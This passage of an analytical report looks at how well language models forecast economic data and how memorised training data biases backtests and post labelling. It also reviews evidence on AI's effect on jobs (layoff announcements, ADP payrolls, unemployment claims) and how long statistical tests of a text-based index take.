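The team's advantage came partly from staying closer to the consensus. Its nowcasts differed from the consensus by 0.26σ on average and were on the correct side of it 54% of the time, compared with 0.97σ and 38% for the single agent. Zhao and colleagues show that a nowcaster beats the consensus only if k < 2φ, where k is the size of its predicted market moves relative to the actual ones and φ is the correlation between the two, calculated without subtracting their means. The team had a k of 0.10 and a φ of 0.25, which meets this condition. The single agent's φ was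 negative, so shrinking its predictions could not have lifted its score above zero. With only a month of releases, the team's lead over the single agent on the LiveMacro Score was not statistically significant.

All four models in the original test have since been superseded. Newer models do well in live forecasting contests, although these cover many kinds of events, not mainly economic releases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular tournament between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

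In another contest, ForecastBench, the result was closer to a tie with the consensus. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were probably as accurate as people with outstanding forecasting records. But *The copier line* points out that entrants could see market prices for some questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it.

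### Why tests on past data mislead

Testing a model on past releases is much faster than waiting for new ones, but the model's training data may already contain the answers. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of US inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they prompted it to forecast as if from earlier dates, the results were as good as existing benchmarks. A likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT recalled the inflation figures from its training data.

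*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact economic figures from before their training cut-off, even when told to ignore events after a historical date. An accurate "forecast" of a past figure could therefore come from memory rather than skill.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall*, found that models also blend first estimates with later revisions, so a model might produce a payroll figure that no agency ever published. On any given date, a model was likely to treat unreleased data as already available.

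Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering*, measured recall by giving models only a date and asking whether US GDP had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. They did this for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should give 0.5.

They compared seven ordinary models with ChronoGPT, a family of small models each trained only on text up to the end of a particular year. ChronoGPT scored 0.48 when the version used for each quarter predated that quarter's outcome. The version trained on text up to the end of 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it could not have known. It may simply associate some dates with growth, so a score of 0.60 does not prove that a model remembers the outcomes.

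The seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six were clearly above 0.48. They evidently remembered something about which periods had strong growth. Too few years had both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models remembered individual quarters.

### Labelling old posts with a model that knows what followed

Remembered data can also affect a model's answers when it isn't asked for a forecast. Suppose someone wrote in autumn 2021, "Everything costs more, but they say it will pass," and an analyst asks a recent model whether the post points to higher or lower inflation. A reader at the time might have found the post ambiguous, but the model was trained on text about the 2022 surge in inflation and may label the post UP for that reason.

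When a language model labels many posts, even a slight bias from remembering what happened next can make the resulting index seem predictive. Suppose an analyst has 100 ambiguous posts from just before inflation rose and 100 from just before it fell, and a reader who didn't know the outcome would label half of each group UP and half DOWN. If the model's memory changes ten labels in each group toward the correct answer, the first group has 60 UP and 40 DOWN, and the second has 40 UP and 60 DOWN. The index then signals both turns correctly, even though the posts contained no information about either.

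Checking the labels by hand may not reveal this, because people who label old posts today also know what happened. This may have affected the Reddit study's labels.

The best evidence on how much remembered data matters comes from central bank documents. Arunkumar and colleagues had language models rate 429 Federal Reserve statements and minutes on questions such as inflation risk, then added the ratings to real-time nowcasts of GDP growth for 2012 to 2024. With ratings from models that could know the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with ratings from models that could not. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. It could easily have missed a 5% advantage from memory, which would be large compared with the gains that many text indicators offer.

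### The remedies and their costs

Live testing is the most reliable remedy, but it is slow. The GDP test covered 50 quarters and still could not detect a 5% difference. Collecting 50 new quarters of data would take more than twelve years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A quicker version is to test only on data from after the model's training cut-off. However, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) notes that popular models have only a short period of such data.

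An analyst can instead use models like ChronoGPT, whose training text ends before the posts being labelled were written. Training them is expensive, and the existing ones are small, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Their training text can also omit things people knew when they wrote the posts. An analyst who used the version with a December 2022 cut-off to label all of 2023's posts would have a model trained on very little text about ChatGPT, which appeared only a month before the cut-off. That would be a serious weakness in an index of AI's effects on jobs.

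Masking dates and names is easier, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can infer what is missing. For example, a model could date a post about queuing outside a supermarket in a face mask to the Covid-19 pandemic. Removing such clues too could remove the information needed to label the post.

Freezing the model means using the same version throughout. The frozen version contains no information from after its training cut-off, so such memories affect only its labels for earlier posts. Its labels for new posts also become less accurate as language changes. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its servers, so an analyst would need one that can be downloaded and stored.

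### Why a new labelling model changes the whole index

An analyst will eventually want to replace the frozen model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts a month mention AI and job loss, of which 200 are genuine reports in January and 260 in June. The old model finds 90% of the genuine reports and wrongly flags 10% of the other posts. The new model finds 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

| | January | June | Change |
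|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports | 200 | 260 | +30% |
| Old model's count | 260 | 308 | +18% |
| New model's count | 176 | 223 | +27% |
| Old model in January, new model in June | 260 | 223 | −14% |

If the analyst switches models in June without relabelling earlier posts, the index falls by 14% while genuine reports rise by 30%. As with the Census Bureau's reworded question, no single ratio converts the old series into the new one, because the new count is 68% of the old one in January and 72% in June. The analyst therefore has to relabel every earlier post, which revises every past value of the index and requires the original text, including posts that users have since deleted.

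Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Arunkumar and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and discarded the rating if the answers disagreed. This check, together with a correction for each model's default answers, changed the accuracy of the GDP nowcasts about as much as replacing the model did.

Readers can mistake a revision of this kind for news. According to *The copier line*, the expert forecasters' published index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score had not changed. The organisers calculate the index relative to a reference value, which had risen.

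Relabelling also brings back the memory problem, because the new model's training data usually covers more of the period that the index tracks. Its labels for January may be more accurate than the old model's, but they can't fairly test what the index could have shown then. An analyst therefore needs to save the labels made at the time as a separate vintage and use those to score the index's forecasts. Running both models on new posts for several months before the switch would show how much of any later change in the index comes from the new model.

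## Measuring AI's effect on jobs as it happens

An index built from posts that a model has labelled still needs to be checked against other data. Employers' announcements, payroll records, unemployment claims and national surveys each cover part of AI's effect on jobs, and several come out every month. They give very different impressions. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, yet new unemployment claims were very low at the end of November.

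### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Its figures for November came out on 3 December, a day before the official payroll report. The table takes its totals from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) and its AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

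| Period | Announced cuts | Share attributed to AI | Cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 2.9% | 1,265 |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 27.9% | 20,992 |
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% | 54,694 |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 20.6% | 142,393 |

Between 2025 and 2026, total announced cuts fell by 41% while AI's share more than quadrupled, so the rise in AI-attributed cuts comes entirely from the higher share. Employers may have replaced more people with AI. They may also have started citing AI for cuts they would have called restructuring a year earlier. The count can't separate these explanations because Challenger records employers' stated reasons without verifying them, as Human Resources Director points out. The count also includes some announced cuts that never happen.

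One large announcement can dominate a month's total of announced job cuts. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI as one of the reasons. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so Procter & Gamble's plan may account for much of the AI total. If the plan contributed 15,000 cuts (a hypothetical figure) and they were spread evenly to the end of 2030, about 300 jobs would be lost each month. A perfect index of actual job losses would therefore have shown almost none of those cuts in November.

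The monthly figures for AI-attributed job cuts are therefore erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gave 6,280 for November 2025, and the company's running totals imply only about 140 for December, unless it has since revised them.

AI-attributed job cuts are also small next to ordinary job loss. They averaged 13,000 a month in 2026, compared with about 780,000 new unemployment claims a month (181,000 a week).

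Official figures can at least confirm that an industry is shrinking. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI. Sellers (2026), in *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs*, reports that insurers' payrolls fell for the 13th month in a row. But those payrolls had also fallen from August to October, when employers in general hardly mentioned AI, so the job losses did not track how often employers blamed AI.

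### The gap for young workers in payroll records

Payroll records show who has a job, unlike announcements, which describe plans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could take over, sorted them into five groups by score, and tracked employment in each group by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

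Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

```
shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%
```

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below what it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Only about half of that gap comes from a fall in employment, and the rest comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations.

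The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The kind of AI use also mattered. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give to its model Claude, and on whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Employment growth for young workers was about 10% lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on handing over whole tasks, but it had no significant relation to working with the model. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office jobs would produce it.

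*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) came out on 12 August, six weeks after the end of the last month it covers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the main series monthly. The headline measure has changed since the first version, which led with a 13% decline based on data up to July 2025. That figure came from a regression that removed changes affecting a whole firm. On the current, simpler measure, the gap in July 2025 was 15%, so comparing 13% with 19% overstates the increase by two percentage points. The regression results also became more sensitive to modelling choices after the researchers improved their data processing.

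### Other explanations for the gap

The most serious objection concerns education. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and young graduates' prospects may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with and without adjusting for the share of graduates:

| Firms in the sample since | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
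|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −18 points | −9 points |
| 2021 | −19 points | −6 points (not significant) |

The adjustment for education may remove too much. If AI is best at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for education hides some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two columns as the ends of a range.

Exposed jobs had also started to do worse before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, when a return to normal should have finished. Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves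 the estimate at −18 points.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that remote work explained much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and found that the link remained. The disagreement suggests that the choice of data alone can change the answer, which matters for a text index because it would resemble profiles and postings more than payrolls.

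It's also unclear how well ADP's customers represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services (−23 and −21 points) but differ in education, health and public administration, where the official survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Part of the difference comes from a revision to the survey's population weights. Without weights, its overall gap is about 5 points.

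Other national data are consistent with the payroll records. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. It compares young workers in exposed and other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. It finds a relative decline of roughly 12–13% in the number of young people in exposed jobs, though the actual number hardly changed. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the chances of finding a job or switching to another fell more for workers with high exposure.

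A Census Bureau study by Tucker also found less early-career hiring in exposed industries, starting immediately after ChatGPT's launch. That timing weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within months. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), some of these trends may have begun before ChatGPT, after accounting for other factors. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs in the ADP data becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI.

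### Why national totals show little

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the whole labour market instead of young workers. It measures how the mix of occupations people work in has changed since November 2022. As Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains, large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. In its first edition, in 2025, the Lab found broad stability, and the mix looked much as it did in the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). In the edition of 14 October 2026, it still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

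Recent graduates' unemployment hasn't jumped either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) focuses on June to August 2026, when an effect should be easiest to see. It finds no spike compared with earlier summers and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. Hiring in exposed occupations could still have weakened, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed.

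The most precise evidence against an effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use among 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records of earnings and hours. They compared changes over time between adopters and others, and could rule out effects larger than 2% for both workers and whole workplaces. Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots, and the content of the work had changed. The paper came out in March 2026, but its records stop in December 2024, so the results don't cover the models of 2025 and 2026. The comparison of individual workers would also miss people whom employers never hired.

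California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) is closer to a live measure. It sorts unemployment insurance claims by how exposed each claimant's last job was to AI. The lab updates it monthly, and the latest edition covers October 2026. The lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) reported no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed occupations as of May. But Ben Hyman, one of the researchers, saw patterns in the Bay Area, in technology-heavy sectors and among exposed workers with degrees, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*.

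The calm totals don't contradict the gap for young workers, because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and in the paper's sample about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. With a gap of 21 percentage points in growth, the missing jobs come to:

```
0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9% of all jobs
```

That accumulated over 43 months. If the same were true of the 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States, and AI had caused all of it, the loss would be about 28,000 jobs a month, well within the official payroll survey's margin of error. The occupational mix would have shifted by less than one percentage point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending their figures to the whole economy, so the 28,000 is better read as an example of a loss that could go unnoticed in the totals than as an estimate.

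Low layoffs can also hide AI's effect on jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the view that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year and regards a wave of AI layoffs as delayed.

The evidence against widespread job displacement up to mid-2026 is strong because it comes from payrolls, surveys and unemployment claims. There is also good evidence that young people's employment in office occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind, but AI could account for anywhere from a small part of that gap to most of it.

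### What a count of posts blaming AI contains

Some text sources already track worry about layoffs. On Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, mentions of "layoffs" and "job insecurity" were more common in late 2025 than in March 2020, according to Fortune (2025). But job losses like those of spring 2020 did not follow. The mentions may have reflected how hard it was to find another job, which would make people fear a layoff more even if layoffs were rare.

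A count of people who say they lost their job to AI would be more specific, but it depends on several things besides displacement:

```
posts blaming AI = U × L × P × [ q·s + (1 − q)·w ]
```

U is the number of users, L is the share who lose a job in the period, and P is the chance that someone who lost a job posts about it. A share q of these posts come from people who lost their job because of AI. Such a person blames AI with probability s, and anyone else wrongly blames it with probability w.

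Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has a million users, 0.5% of them lose a job in a month, and 10% of those post about it once, which gives 500 posts. AI caused the job losses of 4% of the people who posted, or 20, and half of them say so, which gives 10 posts. Of the other 480 people, 5% wrongly blame AI, which adds 24. The total is 34 posts blaming AI, of which fewer than a third are right. The table shows how this total responds to different changes.

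| What changes | Rightly blame AI | Wrongly blame AI | Count | Share of job-loss posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 24 | 34 | 6.8% |
| AI causes twice as many losses | 20 | 24 | 44 | 8.5% |
| Wrong blame doubles | 10 | 48 | 58 | 11.6% |
| Losses from other causes double | 10 | 48 | 58 | 5.9% |
| Everyone is twice as likely to post | 20 | 48 | 68 | 6.8% |

The real doubling of AI's effect raises the count the least. An ordinary recession raises it by more than twice as much, as does a spell of news that makes people readier to blame AI. Dividing the count by all job-loss posts removes the effect of people's readiness to post, but not the effect of people wrongly blaming AI. A recession then lowers the resulting share slightly.

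Software-written posts would add to the count without reflecting any actual job loss. In the example, ten such posts would raise it from 34 to 44, the same increase as if AI's effect had doubled.

Researchers can estimate how often people wrongly blame AI from the job-loss posts of people whose jobs AI could hardly have taken. Suppose the 500 posts come from exposed occupations, and that in the least exposed ones, where AI causes no losses, 5% of job-loss posts blame AI anyway. The difference between the two groups is 6.8% − 5%, or 1.8 percentage points, which equals q × (s − w), or 0.04 × 0.45. If wrong blame doubles in both groups, the number of the 500 posts that blame AI rises from 34 to 58, but the difference only falls to 11.6% − 10%, or 1.6 points.

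This comparison assumes that people in both groups are equally likely to blame AI wrongly. They probably aren't, because programmers read more about AI replacing programmers than roofers read about AI replacing roofers. If the rate of wrong blame doubled only in the exposed group, the difference would rise from 1.8 to 6.6 points with no change in displacement. The comparison also needs more data, about 1,300 job-loss posts from each group, to distinguish a difference of 1.8 points from zero.

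The formula also leaves out people who were never hired, although the payroll evidence points to reduced hiring. A classifier like JoblessBERT, which identifies people who are out of work for any reason, would find some of them. But a graduate who gets no reply to an application is even less able to tell whether AI was the cause than someone whose manager gave a reason.

### Figures that could serve as a target

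No single series could confirm every factor in the formula, but several could each test part of it.

| Possible target | How often | What a match would confirm | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims by state | Weekly | Posts show when and where people lose jobs | The cause, and jobs never filled |
| California claims by AI exposure | Monthly | Posts show losses in jobs that AI could affect | Whether AI did affect them |
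| Employment by occupation and age (ADP) | Monthly | Posts also reflect weaker hiring | The cause, and firms outside ADP |
| Firms' survey answers about AI | Yearly or less often | Workers and firms blame AI at the same times | The number of jobs, and whether either is right |
| Legally required layoff notices | As employers file them | Posts refer to real layoffs | Often the cause, and smaller layoffs |
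| Challenger's AI-attributed cuts | Monthly | Workers' and employers' explanations agree | Whether the explanations are right |

Unemployment claims by state are the best test of whether posts track job loss, because they are frequent and cover every cause. The California data are more useful for studying AI, because an analyst could test whether posts from occupations exposed to AI predict those occupations' share of next month's claims. A recession that hit all occupations equally would not change that share. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* breaks the claims down by age, industry and region, so an analyst could also check whether posts from the Bay Area match claims there. However, the exposure scores only show which tasks AI could do, and claims leave out people who don't file or who quickly find another job, as TechInformed notes.

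ADP's employment series by age and occupation is the only target in the table that would register a fall in hiring. Daily job postings could offer a faster measure, and Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, includes those from the job site Indeed among his regular indicators. But AI may be changing how reliably postings reflect plans to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to advertise more jobs that they had less intention of filling.

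Layoff notices are more useful for checking individual posts than as a time series. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports notices covering more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream accounted for 2,346 of them and Comcast for 875, so two companies' decisions determined most of the total. But each notice gives a place, a number of workers and a date. If posts from Bakersfield, California, mention losing a job at Dreyer's around 19 December, an analyst can match them to the notice for that plant, which covers 1,095 workers. If a site closed for a documented reason unrelated to AI, the proportion of posts about its job losses that blame AI would also directly measure how often people wrongly blame AI.

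Challenger's count is the weakest target, although it is the only monthly one in the table that lists AI as a cause. Newspapers report the count, so posts could match the announcements simply because workers repeat their employers' explanation.

### How long a test takes

An analyst who picks one of these targets has to wait for enough releases to tell a real improvement from luck. For each release, the analyst calculates how much adding the posts reduced the squared error, as in the Diebold-Mariano test. If these reductions have a true average of d and a standard deviation of s, their average over n releases has a standard error of s/√n.

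A one-sided test at the 5% level requires the measured average to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass such a test 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.49 in total. Solving for n gives:

```
n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 6.2 × (s/d)²
```

| d as a share of s | Releases needed | Weekly target | Monthly target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 6 months | 2 years |
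| 0.3 | 69 | 16 months | 6 years |
| 0.2 | 155 | 3 years | 13 years |
| 0.1 | 620 | 12 years | 52 years |

The Reddit study's results suggest which row is realistic, because the Diebold-Mariano statistic is roughly √n × d/s and the study covered 72 months. The result for headline inflation was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, which puts d/s between about 0.19 and 0.27. The result for unemployment was not significant even at the 10% level, so d/s was below about 0.15. At 0.15, a monthly target would need 276 releases, or 23 years. Both ratios are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 120 series.

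The formula also assumes that the differences are independent from one release to the next. If the posts help mainly during turbulent periods, the releases where they help will cluster together, and each will add less information. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps, the number of releases needed rises from 155 to about 288, or five and a half years of weekly data.

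Testing many places at once shortens the wait. Suppose an analyst scores weekly claims in 50 states, each with a d/s of 0.2, and the differences have a correlation of 0.2 between any two states. Averaging across the states then reduces the requirement from 155 weeks to:

```
155 × (1 + 49 × 0.2) / 50 ≈ 33 weeks
```

In theory, three or four weeks would be enough if the states were independent, but they aren't, because national news and changes to the platform affect posts everywhere. California's tracker could benefit similarly from splitting its data by region and industry. An annual survey has no such remedy and would take 155 years to produce 155 releases.

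The analyst also has to decide beforehand how long the test will run. Someone who checks after every release and stops at the first significant result will declare a useless index successful far more than 5% of the time.

An analyst could check much sooner whether people blame AI correctly, because that doesn't require a series. The analyst could sample 300 posts that blame AI, ask the writers which tasks they did, and find out whether the employer now uses AI for those tasks or has hired someone else to do them. If 29% of the posts were right, as in the example, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Many cases would remain doubtful, since a firm can adopt AI and lose customers in the same month. But repeating the check every few months with the same rules would show whether mistaken blame was becoming more common.
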